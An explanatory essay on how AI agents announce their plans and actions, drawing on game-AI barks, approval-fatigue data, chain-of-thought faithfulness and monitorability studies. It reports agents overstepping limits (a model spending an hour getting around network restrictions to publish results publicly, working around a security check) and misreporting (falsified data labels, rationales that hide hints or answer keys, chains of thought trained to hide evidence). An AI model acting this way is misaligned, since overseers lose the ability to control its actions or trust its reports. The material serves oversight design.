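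The researchers first asked six people without special training to draw deceptive paths for a simple robot. In 67 percent of cases, they exaggerated the movement towards a decoy, a goal the robot wasn't going to. In 14 percent they alternated between suggesting one goal and the other, and in about 5 percent they kept the goal ambiguous for as long as possible.

The model can produce all of these. To use a decoy, the program maximizes the decoy's probability. To stay ambiguous, it keeps the probabilities of the two goals as close as possible. In the example, a robot that moved straight up between A and B would keep both at 50 percent. When the researchers tested the paths on observers, the decoy strategy was the most deceptive, as the model predicted. A decoy makes observers confident in the wrong answer instead of leaving them unsure, as an ambiguous path does.

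The decoy stopped being the most effective strategy when the robot had to deceive the same person repeatedly, as one would expect if people learn that the robot usually ends up at the other goal. Deception improved some people's impressions of the robot, but it could damage their trust, especially if they thought it was intentional. Some people didn't believe a robot could deceive them on purpose and explained its behavior another way.

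A game designer could use a decoy to make an enemy's feint convincing. For someone supervising a robot, decoys are a serious problem, because an honest path and a deceptive one can start with the same movement. A robot that moves from (0,0) to (1,0) might be showing the observer that it is going to B, or it might be using B as a decoy on its way to A. In both cases, the observer should be 77 percent sure that the goal is B. The observer can't use the legibility score to tell the difference, because calculating it requires knowing the true goal.

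## Having software agents state their plans and actions

A software agent can write down what it intends to do, although it has no body for people to watch. Suppose an online shop's owner asks an agent to move the checkout to a new version of its payment library. The model behind the agent writes a tool call, such as a command to list the project's files. The surrounding program runs the command and adds the output to the text the model is working from, and the model writes the next call. It may search the code, edit it, run the tests, read the errors and edit again, for hundreds of calls, until it writes a closing message instead of another call.

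An owner who looks up halfway through a task is much like the *F.E.A.R.* player who saw only the soldier diving through the window. The owner can see a command on the screen, but can't tell from it whether the work is going to plan or whether something failed ten minutes ago and the agent is trying something else.

### When an agent can tell the user something

Many coding agents have a mode for showing a plan before they start. Snowflake's *Agent mode and Plan mode* describes one where the agent can read the code and ask questions but can't change any files. It produces a structured plan, which the user reviews and approves before the agent writes any code. The plan resembles the icons above enemies in *Slay the Spire*, except that the game has already settled the monster's move, while an agent writes its plan before it has tried anything and may have to abandon it.

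A short message before a tool call is closer to a bark. OpenAI calls it a tool preamble, which Vellum defines as an explanation that GPT-5 writes for the user before using a tool. The shop's agent might write, "I'm checking which files use the old library." OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* still lists preambles as important for work that involves many tools. According to Winsome Marketing, OpenAI described updates for GPT-5.1 every 6 steps or 8 tool calls, plus a comment before any long series of calls. Routine updates would be one or two sentences long and report concrete outcomes and next steps. A regular schedule limits the number of messages, which *Halo* did by filtering events, but it doesn't account for which calls matter.

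The agent can also show a preview and wait for approval. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes a Manual mode in which the coding agent Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The preview is like an attack's wind-up, except that the ogre's club comes down whether or not the player has understood, while the agent waits for an answer. The user therefore doesn't have to react quickly, but does need the patience to answer each request.

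An agent can also announce when its plan changes. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed, so Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, until an automatic check stopped it. Claude was still trying to share the report, but with a different audience. A user who had approved the original plan would want to know about that change before Claude acted on it.

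Finally, the agent's software can keep a log of every call and its result. A log is useful to someone who wasn't watching, and it can be as long as necessary because people can search it. But it can't prevent mistakes if nobody opens it until the run is over.

### A procedure for deciding what to announce

Before each call, the software can check three things:

1. **Reversibility.** Could the user undo the action, and how easily? Restoring an earlier version of a file takes seconds, but nobody can unsend an email.
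2. **Reach beyond the task.** Would the action affect anything the user didn't hand over for this job, such as a colleague's files, a live service or the public internet?
3. **Departure from the plan.** Would somebody who had read the plan be surprised?

An action that the user can't undo should wait for approval even if the plan mentions it, because approving "tell the customers" isn't the same as approving the email. An action should also wait if it both reaches beyond the task and departs from the plan. If it does only one of these, the agent can post a notice and carry on. Everything else can go in the log. For the online shop, the results might look like this:

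| Tool call | Can the owner undo it? | Beyond the task? | In the plan? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the checkout code | Yes | No | Yes | Log |
| Edit the shipping code, which turns out to use the same library | Yes | No | No | Notice |
| Install the library on a test server that other developers use | Yes | Yes | Yes | Notice |
| Turn off a failing security check on that server | Yes | Yes | No | Ask and wait |
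| Email customers about the change | No | Yes | Yes | Ask and wait |

Anthropic graded harmful actions in real sessions on two scales. One ran from 0, for something fully reversible in the user's own workspace, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

The software has to rank an action by its situation as well as the name of the command. Sending code to a private repository is routine, but the same command can leak the code if the repository is public. Anthropic's automatic check therefore looks at where the code is going. It also checks the current state of the files before a command that could discard unsaved changes. Valve's dialogue rules tested the situation in much the same way.

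Suppose the shop's agent makes 400 tool calls. It reads or searches files 290 times, makes 60 edits covered by the plan, and runs tests 32 times. The remaining 18 calls are consequential enough for a notice or a request for approval. If every call came with a notice and the owner spent 5 seconds on each, reading them would take about 33 minutes. If the agent reported only the 18 consequential calls, the owner could spend 20 seconds on each and finish in 6 minutes.

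An update after every 8 calls would be quicker still, since reading 50 updates at 5 seconds each would take just over 4 minutes. But many of the 18 consequential calls would run before the owner read about them.

The owner can use those 20 seconds well only if the notice is specific. "Cleaning up the database" gives them almost no information. The agent could instead write, "I'm about to delete 214 test orders from the shared database because they use the old format. There's a backup from this morning." This notice includes the action, the amount, the reason and the way to undo it.

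The savings also depend on ranking the calls correctly, because the owner won't see a dangerous call that the software has classed as routine. It makes sense to include borderline cases, since twelve more notices would add only 4 minutes. The agent shouldn't do all the ranking itself, because a model that has misunderstood the task may misjudge what falls outside it.

### Plans that look right

A plan helps only if people can spot its mistakes. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 online participants and an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old and weak model by current standards. Each participant worked through six simulated everyday tasks, such as booking flights or paying a credit card bill. The agent wrote a numbered plan and then turned each main step into one action. Of four groups of 60 to 64 people, one could edit the plans, one could approve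 or correct each action, one could do both, and one could do neither.

Three of the six plans were flawed. One, for a currency task, put the two required transactions into a single step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction unless somebody split the step. The tutorial had explained this rule, but in the two groups that couldn't edit the plan, 80 and 89 percent of people still trusted it to produce the right result, which it never did. In the two groups that could edit it, only 10 and 13 percent got the right result.

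Editing could also ruin a good plan. In an alarm-setting task, the agent succeeded 95 and 89 percent of the time in the groups that left its plan alone, but only 75 and 82 percent of the time in the groups that could change it.

Approving individual actions helped more in one task. The agent had a sound plan for a trip to Japan but tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The result was correct for 22 to 23 percent of people who could intervene at that point, compared with 3 to 6 percent of those who couldn't. More than three quarters of the people who could intervene still ended up with a wrong result.

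Across all six tasks, neither kind of involvement significantly improved the results or people's ability to judge when to trust the agent. People who got involved reported more mental load and less confidence. One participant thought the plans were much too detailed. Another mostly left them alone because "they looked fine", but realized that a couple had needed more work.

He and colleagues probably overstate how badly people judged some of the plans, because they counted trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake. In the credit card task, the agent's imperfect plan still led to the right result 78 percent of the time when nobody intervened, so people who trusted it to work were usually right. The currency task doesn't have this problem, because that plan always failed if nobody changed it.

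The agent still failed in 235 of the 717 cases where the plan was of high quality. In nearly half of these failures, it chose the right kind of action but got a detail wrong. A message such as "Booking your flight" could be true while the agent books the wrong day, so a preview of an action needs to include details such as the date, amount or recipient.

He and colleagues suggest showing, beside each step of the plan, the action the agent would take, while the user is still editing the plan. In the currency task, people would have seen two transactions in the plan and only one in the list of actions. They also suggest having the agent simulate the whole task first, so the user can see the outcome before deciding whether to change anything. They didn't test either idea. A simulation would work well for booking a flight, but less well for an email, where the outcome depends on how people respond.

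An older experiment, reported by Mercado and colleagues (2016) in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, was more encouraging. Participants directed a group of unmanned vehicles with help from a program that recommended a first and second choice of plan for each mission. They each completed eight missions with each of three displays, which revealed different amounts about the program. Outside information, such as what the commander wanted, made the program's advice wrong in three of every eight missions. When the display revealed more, people performed better and trusted the program more, without a heavier workload or slower responses.

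The way people had to judge the plans may explain some of the difference. Mercado's participants always had two plans to compare, whereas participants in the He study had only one and could easily miss its flaw if they had forgotten a rule from the tutorial. If so, an agent that shows a plan could also show the main alternative it rejected.

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments on this kind of transparency. It seemed to help when people had to judge proposals or supervise a system that they could take over, but the results were less clear when they only watched. The evidence is fairly weak, because most of the experiments used students or other non-experts, and some had as few as 10 participants.

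Some of the experiments also tested what a message should contain. Nuclear plant operators understood the situation better when spoken messages explained why equipment had failed as well as what had failed. But when a robot announced that it was turning left because of an obstacle on the right, adding that this would avoid a collision didn't help, presumably because people could work that out for themselves. As with barks, reasons are most useful when they aren't obvious.

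More information can also distract people. In another experiment with nuclear plant operators, those who had separate displays showing what the automation was doing noticed fewer problems in the plant itself. A user could similarly spend so much time reading an agent's messages that they forget to check its work.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve one action after another eventually stop paying attention, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless and right to approve, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

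Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. In the shop example, the owner would pass 50 prompts on the 60 routine edits alone if each needed approval.

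The testers may have been less careful than real users because they weren't working on their own code. Anthropic also published these figures to support its decision to replace most prompts with an automatic check. Still, it would be surprising if real users caught nearly everything when paid testers missed more than 8 out of 10.

Users seem to take plans more seriously than individual permission requests. They reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents and 3 percent of the requests. A plan usually arrives once, while the user is still thinking about the task, and it contains choices they may have opinions about. But users could reject a plan because they prefer a different approach and still miss the sort of flaw that He's participants missed.

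Many users turn the prompts off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. An earlier Anthropic study, republished in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), looked at how users' oversight changes with experience. Blockchain News reports that new users approved everything automatically in roughly 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent after they had used Claude Code 750 times. Interruptions also rose, from about 5 percent of turns to about 9 percent.

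Experienced users may be letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong, instead of approving each action. Anthropic acknowledges that some of this shift could also come from people adjusting the settings to suit themselves, because Claude Code asked for approval of every action by default at the time. Either way, a user who relies on interrupting has to notice the problem in time, so good notices of the agent's plans and actions become more important.

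Anthropic's remedy is a second model that reviews the actions. Those it judges safe go ahead, and if it blocks one, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for manual approval. Recent versions of Claude Code start with this automatic review turned on.

In the experiment, the reviewing model blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89 percent. The testers caught only 6 that the model missed, so 110 would still have got through if each command had needed approval from both. Anthropic also found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 2.4 percent of automatically reviewed sessions, compared with 6.3 percent of manually approved ones. But its safety system had already flagged all of these sessions, and people who choose different modes may be doing different work.

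Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. This fits the procedure above, because a person who has to approve only a few actions a day is much more likely to read each one properly.

### Where the comparison with games breaks down

Game designers know every action their characters can take, and they can cut the ones that are too hard to explain, as the developers of *Into the Breach* did. An agent's developer can limit its tools, but a single general-purpose tool makes the list of possible actions practically endless. Many Claude Code users, for example, let the agent run any Python program without asking. That one permission covers programs that delete files, send messages or change a database.

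Developers can't write a notice in advance for every action an agent might take, so the model has to describe each action at the time. Its description may be vague or wrong, and may not give the real reason for the action. But developers can list the most important consequences in advance. If notices about these always began with a plain word such as "deletes", "publishes", "pays" or "shares", users could learn to look for it, just as players learn to listen for "grenade".

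Designers can also slow an attack down until players can read it, as Sucker Punch did with the first blow in a series. Nothing requires an agent to work at a readable pace. If the shop's agent made a call every 2 seconds, it would finish all 400 in a little over 13 minutes. An owner who spent 5 seconds on each notice would have read only 160 by then, and would need another 20 minutes to read the rest, when it would be too late to stop any of those actions. Making the agent wait after every call would prevent this but bring back approval fatigue. It makes more sense to stop it only for the few actions that need a decision.

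### A model that published its results

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods. In one test, it found a better way to train a small language model for a public benchmark. It was told to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but it instead followed the benchmark's instructions, under which participants normally submit results on the public site GitHub. OpenAI's restrictions should have kept it from reaching the outside world. The model spent about an hour finding a way around them, then published its work. Earlier models had given up on that step.

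A plan might have revealed the problem before the work began, but only if it named the destination, since "Post the results" could have meant Slack or GitHub. The model would also have had to choose GitHub before it wrote the plan.

Messages before each tool call would probably have been less useful, because somebody would have had to read a series of small technical steps during that hour and realize what they added up to. OpenAI points out that each step in a long run can look acceptable on its own even when nobody would have approved the outcome.

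The submission should have required approval because it was public and went against the instructions. But a model that can get around a restriction on outside access might also get around an approval prompt. A log would have helped OpenAI work out what happened but couldn't have undone the publication. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it and used the method in their own entries.

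The most useful notice would probably have come when the model first ran into the restriction and kept going. It could have been as simple as "I can't reach GitHub from here, so I'm looking for another way." Almost anyone who knew the instructions would have understood the problem and had up to an hour to act. The software that enforces the restriction could also send this notice, so it wouldn't depend on the model's cooperation.

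Even then, the agent should have to stop and wait. In another incident that OpenAI describes, the model openly explained in its comments to the user that it was working around a security check, but the explanation didn't prevent the workaround.

After these incidents, OpenAI suspended access to the model and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who then decides whether to continue. OpenAI also made long sessions easier for users to inspect. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the problem situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the missed ones to be of low severity. The company ran this test itself on problems it already knew about, so the monitor could do worse on new ones.

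OpenAI deliberately made the monitor cautious at first and has since been trying to reduce unnecessary interruptions without weakening it. If it often paused for no good reason, users would soon learn to click "continue" without reading the alert.

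## Checking that what is announced matches the decision

A user who clicks "continue" because of an agent's message needs that message to be true. If the agent writes that it has backed up the database when it hasn't, the user is worse off than with no message, because they might otherwise have made a backup themselves.

An announcement can relate to an action in four ways:

| The announcement | A soldier in a game | A software agent |
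|---|---|---|
| Helps to produce the action | He orders a squad mate to open a door, and the squad mate does so because of the order | It writes a plan, and the written plan guides its later steps |
| Comes after the decision but reports it accurately | The program has already sent him towards the crates when it plays "Moving up!" | It lists the files it has just edited, and the list is right |
| Has nothing behind it | He calls for help, but the game has no code for sending any | It promises to watch the server overnight, but its run ends with that message |
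| Contradicts the action | He shouts "Falling back!" and charges | It reports that it left the live database alone after changing it |

Someone who has only the announcement can't tell which of these it is.

### What lay behind the lines in *F.E.A.R.*

Orkin explains that in *F.E.A.R.*, the program chose every spoken line after the squad layer had decided what the soldiers would do. The soldiers received their orders as data from that layer, so the shout and the movement had the same cause, and the soldiers should have fought the same way with the sound files deleted. One player praised the soldiers on a forum because they gave each other orders and "actually DO what they're told", thinking that the spoken orders produced the actions.

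A line chosen after the decision can still be accurate, and a player who acts on it will usually be right, but it can go out of date. Each soldier weighed his orders against his other goals, and could put escaping danger ahead of an order to advance. In one of Orkin's examples, a soldier is on his way to new cover when the player throws a grenade there, so he flees and ends up somewhere unexpected. If he had announced the move, the grenade would have made the announcement false within seconds.

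The program played the call for reinforcements when a soldier was the last survivor of his squad, but the developers never wrote any way for him to bring in help. As players went on through the level, they met more soldiers and assumed that these were the reinforcements. Players could still correctly infer from the line that the rest of the squad was dead.

Players also drew false conclusions from movement alone, as when they thought a soldier was flanking them but he was only moving to cover. If the developers had added the line "I'm flanking him!", it would have described the soldier's route correctly but implied the wrong reason for it. The reason matters for predicting what he'll do next. A player who thinks the soldier is flanking will watch the side door in the next room, but if the only cover is straight ahead, the soldier will come from the front.

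Players had little reason to doubt any of this. More enemies did turn up, soldiers did appear at their side, and nobody could look inside the program during a fight. The false beliefs also did players little harm and made the fight feel more dangerous, which is worthwhile in a game. A player who expects reinforcements will probably reload and find cover, which is sensible anyway with more enemies ahead. But an owner who believes in a backup that doesn't exist could lose a year of orders.

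### Explanations that people liked

People can like an explanation that has no connection with the real reason for an action. *Rationalization* (Harrison, Ehsan and colleagues, 2017) proposed explaining a program's behavior as if a person had performed it. It treated this as translation from a game's state and latest move into a sentence in plain English. The test case was *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road and then a river. According to *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020), which looks back on the project, 12 players supplied 225 explanations in this phase, and a set of rules generated more in the same style. Then 53 people watched videos of three agents explaining their actions in different ways.

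For *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) collected more than 2,000 explanations from 60 people. The game paused for 10 seconds after each move while players said aloud why they had made it. Speech recognition transcribed their words, and players could correct the text. The researchers then trained a neural network to generate an explanation from the state of the board, the frog's position, its latest move and its remaining lives.

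One version of the network received only the 7-by-7 area around the frog, and the other received the whole board. For the same move to the right, the first generated a sentence about avoiding cars to the left and in front. The second generated one about moving the frog nearer the center, where it would have more time to react to a car from either side.

The researchers asked 128 people to watch five moves and rate three explanations of each. One came from the network, one was a human explanation that three researchers had agreed was the best, and one was a human explanation picked at random. Participants rated on a five-point scale whether each explanation made them confident in the character's ability, seemed human, justified the move, and helped them understand why the character behaved as it did. The network's explanations scored higher than the random ones on all four questions but lower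 than the researchers' picks.

Another 65 people compared the two versions of the network directly. The whole-board version made 48 of them more confident in the agent, compared with 15 for the other version. For a companion robot that had just made a mistake, 46 preferred the whole-board version's style and 17 preferred the other version's shorter style. For a robot that had done something unexpected, the split was 45 to 18.

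Participants thought the whole-board explanations came from an agent that planned further ahead, though both versions explained the same moves and differed only in wording. The moves in the rating study came from human players, so there was no agent's decision for the explanations to match. Participants were judging how well an explanation suited what they saw on the screen, and the question about understanding measured only whether they felt they understood.

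The whole-board explanations could be unfaithful in another way. The researchers found that a program could learn to play *Frogger* well when its input was only a small window around the frog. If the network used the whole board to explain that program's moves, it could cite a distant truck that was not in the program's input.

Ehsan and colleagues wrote that their explanations don't necessarily reveal the agent's true decision process, and that they gave up accuracy for speed. This seems fine for a cheerful game companion, but someone investigating why a robot hit a wall would need the real reason.

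### Testing a model's written reasoning

A language model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer or action. Unlike the *Frogger* explanations, this text comes before the answer and can help produce the decision, because each word the model writes depends partly on the words already there. Many researchers go further and treat the text as an explanation of the decision. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought did so, including 17 of the 27 about autonomous systems.

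But a model can also reach an answer because of something it never writes down. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tests for this, and *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the method and repeats it with other models. The researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, they conclude that the hint influenced it and check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint. The faithfulness score is the share of influenced answers for which it does.

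The hints were of six kinds. One attributed the answer to an expert, and another claimed the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. A third put the answer in tags that looked like data about the question. The others were a visual pattern, information about how a program would grade the answer, and a statement that the answer came from unauthorized access to the answer key.

According to Young, Anthropic found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. Someone reading Claude's reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in three cases out of four. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning.

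Young tested 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The five kinds of verbal hint changed the answer in 10,276 runs, or about a third of the time. Another model judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 7,161 of these runs, or 69.7 percent. The acknowledgment rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models didn't reliably acknowledge hints more often.

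These rates depend heavily on the scoring. Young's second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, found 8,485 acknowledgments, or 82.6 percent. The number of runs with no acknowledgment fell from 3,115 to 1,791, although the models' text was the same. The results differed most for the expert hint, at 53.9 percent with the first method and 97.3 percent with the second. This may be because a keyword search would count a mention of a professor's opinion as an acknowledgment, even if the model didn't admit that the opinion settled its answer.

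DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent for faithfulness in Young's test, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's. Young suggests that his hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgments. A faithfulness percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints and scoring rule were used.

Young also found that models mentioned the hint far more often in their reasoning than in their final answers. On a rough keyword count, the averages were 87.5 and 28.6 percent, and for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B the figures were 93 and 0 percent. Young takes this to mean that the models suppress the acknowledgment, but final answers are shorter and naturally leave a lot out. Either way, a user who reads only the answer usually won't find out about the hint.

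*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even on ordinary questions without planted hints. One warning sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports each with a different argument. For example, it might answer "yes" when asked whether one river is longer than another, and "yes" again when the rivers are swapped.

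Zaman and Srivastava object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests confuse an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. A model's computation has a huge number of small influences, and any readable account must omit most of them. For some models, more than half of the texts that failed the hint test passed other faithfulness tests. Models also mentioned the hints much more often with a larger reasoning budget.

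This is a fair objection to calling every omission a lie. A soldier who shouts "I've got nowhere to go!" also leaves out nearly everything that went into his decision. But some omissions matter more than others to someone supervising an agent. If a model takes its answer from a leaked answer key but explains it with three paragraphs of chemistry, the supervisor needs to know about the key, whatever researchers call the omission.

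### When a task requires written reasoning

*CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that a supervisor doesn't need a model's chain of thought to be perfectly faithful. It treats the chain of thought as a scratchpad. A person can add 2 and 3 in their head but needs paper to multiply two five-digit numbers, and the working will then be on the paper. Likewise, a model can use a hint that gives away the answer without writing anything down, as Anthropic's did, but it would probably need written reasoning to plan an elaborate act of sabotage.

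METR therefore made some of the clues harder. One of its 131 clues gave the answer only as a sum involving the length of a Latin phrase. METR also replaced multiple-choice questions, which a model can get right by guessing, with hard math problems that the model had failed ten times out of ten. If the model solved one when given a clue, it had almost certainly used the clue.

METR examined 21,272 runs in which the model couldn't work out the clue without writing. It found only three where the text plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue, and even those might have been labeling errors. Counting either one as a pass is a looser standard than Anthropic's. A model that wrote out the calculation but falsely claimed to have seen it in a dream would pass.

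METR also gave another model the math problem, the reasoning and the answer, but not the clue, and asked it to detect whether a clue had been used. This detector caught 99.3 percent of the runs that used a clue and cleared 96.2 percent of those that didn't. It still caught about 99 percent when the clues were so easy that the first model didn't need to write anything to use them.

A detector this good could still raise many false alarms where bad behavior is rare. Suppose an agent does something it shouldn't in 10 of its 1,000 runs. The detector would catch 9 or 10 of those, but it would also flag about 38 of the other 990. Only about one in five alerts would be real, which is manageable if someone can check all 48 or so flagged runs.

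The experiment also needed an unnatural prompt, because models often ignored the clues otherwise. Using a clue in a math problem is only a stand-in for the behavior people worry about. But METR is convincing on its main point, that the text is most informative when the model needs it to do the task.

### Reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* turned this practical question into a measure called monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict something of interest about an agent's behavior, such as whether it has deceived anyone. OpenAI found that models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor. At the scales it was then using, reinforcement learning (training that makes high-scoring attempts more likely) didn't seem to reduce monitorability much.

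By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting lower monitorability for its new model, GPT-6 Astra, than for the previous one, GPT-5.6 Sol (*Safety overview*, 2026). Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its chain of thought and better able to control what it wrote there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

Monitorability also fell in tests where nobody encouraged Astra to hide anything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which Astra did a task and a second model answered a question about what Astra had done. The second model could see Astra's reasoning, its actions, or both. In some tests, OpenAI planted information, and the second model had to work out whether that information had changed Astra's answer.

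Most of the decline came from Astra often writing less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. The gap narrowed when OpenAI compared longer texts, but it remained on two kinds of task. In those tasks, the planted information shifted Astra's answers, while its reasoning gave what OpenAI calls an "independent-looking rationale". This resembles the *Frogger* explanations, which give a plausible account of the action but leave out what caused it.

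In a set of coding tasks, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differed partly in their wording. Astra often described a workaround as ordinary reorganization of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described it as bypassing the constraint. OpenAI doesn't think this necessarily shows deliberate concealment, but a monitor could still miss the workaround.

Astra's actions and final answers were easier to monitor than its predecessor's. In two of the tests, this was because its final answers cited the planted information more often, the reverse of the pattern Young found. OpenAI doesn't count all of the improvement as real, because some of it came from the second model misjudging GPT-5.6 Sol. Overall, a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions still did worse with Astra than with its predecessor.

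Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning, which weakens METR's argument. METR's results apply to tasks that require written reasoning, and each such advance leaves fewer of those tasks. OpenAI cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task Astra can manage without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. OpenAI has no plans to let users turn off Astra's reasoning entirely, but Astra can still write very little when reasoning is on.

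OpenAI released Astra anyway because it judged the model more likely than its predecessor to respect safety and security restrictions. That's a reasonable consideration, since an agent that rarely misbehaves needs less monitoring. But some of the evidence for good behavior comes from monitoring, so a decline in monitoring also makes it harder to be sure the model behaves well. OpenAI acknowledges that if the trend continued, it would soon be much less confident of detecting many forms of misbehavior. It says it won't accept a decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that the model behaves well.

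Fortune (2026) reports that Astra's "looped" design also worried several safety experts. The design lets the model pass information through the same layers repeatedly before writing the next word, and the experts feared that other companies would take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability. OpenAI is quite confident that the design isn't what made Astra better at controlling its chain of thought.

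### How training can spoil the signal

If training rewards a model's text for how it looks to a reader, the model may learn to write what makes a good impression instead of reporting its decision. Suppose a model earns 1 point for each correct answer, and somebody has accidentally left the answer key in its files. The developer notices the model writing "I'll copy this from the key" and adds a grader, a program that reads the chain of thought and deducts half a point whenever it mentions copying.

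If the model can solve 40 percent of the problems honestly, doing so earns 0.4 points on average. Copying and mentioning it earns 0.5, and copying without mentioning it earns 1. Training favors the highest-scoring behavior, so the model will probably learn to copy without mentioning it. The developer wanted to stop the copying but would instead lose the evidence of it. Without the grader, mentioning the key would not have lowered the score, and the developer could have read about the leak and fixed it.

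For this reason, OpenAI aims to keep graders from scoring the chain of thought, but its *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* reports that graders had read the reasoning during the training of some of its models. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still expects that enough grading of the chain of thought would damage monitorability. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, by Redwood Research, an outside AI safety group, mostly agrees with the analysis.

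Anthropic has made similar mistakes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 percent of the chains of thought for Claude Mythos to the program that calculates rewards. The error also affected two earlier models and went unnoticed for a long time. A bug can therefore cause a company to grade the reasoning even when it sincerely means to follow a policy against doing so.

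Following the policy may not be enough either. OpenAI is fairly confident that no significant grading of this kind affected Astra, yet Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning. OpenAI is still investigating why.

The policy also covers only the reasoning. Graders normally score the final answer and the actions, so the notices and summaries that an agent writes for its user can come under the same pressure. If a grader prefers confident summaries, training could produce an agent that reports "All tests pass" too readily.

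Supervisors still have good reason to read the chain of thought, because they often can't tell an honest mistake from deliberately poor work by looking at actions alone. OpenAI's monitors did substantially better when they could see the reasoning. If an agent writes that it is about to copy the answer key, the supervisor should take that seriously. But the supervisor learns much less when the agent writes nothing suspicious, especially if the text is short.

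### Checks that don't depend on the agent's word

The simplest check is to compare each announcement with a log from the software that runs the tool calls, because an agent's own summary could repeat a mistake in the announcement. If the agent announced that it would delete 214 test orders from the shared database, the log should show that 214 orders were deleted from that database after the announcement. A game developer can do the same with barks by recording every "Reloading!" and checking whether the soldier reloads within the next two seconds.

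This comparison can catch false reports that a follow-up question would miss. Apollo Research tested Astra for OpenAI on a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. When Apollo asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or withheld a correction. Apollo cautioned that Astra's low rate is not strong evidence of good behavior, because Astra often wrote that it might be in a test.

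The log also shows whether an agent waited for an answer. In simulated cybersecurity tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra often asked the user for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages. Anyone who read only the request would have thought a person was still in control.

Another check is to change the stated reason and see whether the action changes. If a soldier shouts "I've got nowhere to go!", the developer can put an unoccupied crate beside him and rerun the scene. If he stays where he is and keeps shouting, the line doesn't depend on the lack of cover.

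The same test works on an agent, but it takes more runs because a model's output varies. Suppose the shop's agent schedules the new checkout for 3 a.m. and gives the reason that few customers are online then. On a test copy of the system, the owner can change the traffic figures so that the quietest time is noon. If the agent chooses 3 a.m. in 18 of 20 runs with the original figures and 17 of 20 with the new ones, the traffic probably wasn't the reason. If the second count drops to 3, the traffic clearly mattered.

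A failed test doesn't prove that the stated reason was false. The agent might have had two good reasons, such as light traffic and an empty office, and either could have been enough alone. The owner can check this by changing both together. They can also change something the agent never mentioned, such as the order in which the instructions list the times. If that changes the choice, the explanation left out an influence, as in the hint experiments.

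Both checks start from the agent's announcements, so neither can find actions it didn't announce. To find those, someone has to start from the log and count the consequential actions that had no announcement. The person or program that decides which actions are consequential should do so without seeing the announcements, to avoid adopting the agent's view of what matters.

In the earlier example, the shop's agent made 400 tool calls, of which 18 were consequential. Suppose it posted 17 notices, and the owner compared them with the log:

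| Result of the comparison | Count |
|---|---|
| Notice matches a consequential call in every detail | 14 |
| Notice describes a consequential call wrongly | 1 |
| Notice has no corresponding call | 2 |
| Consequential call has no notice | 3 |

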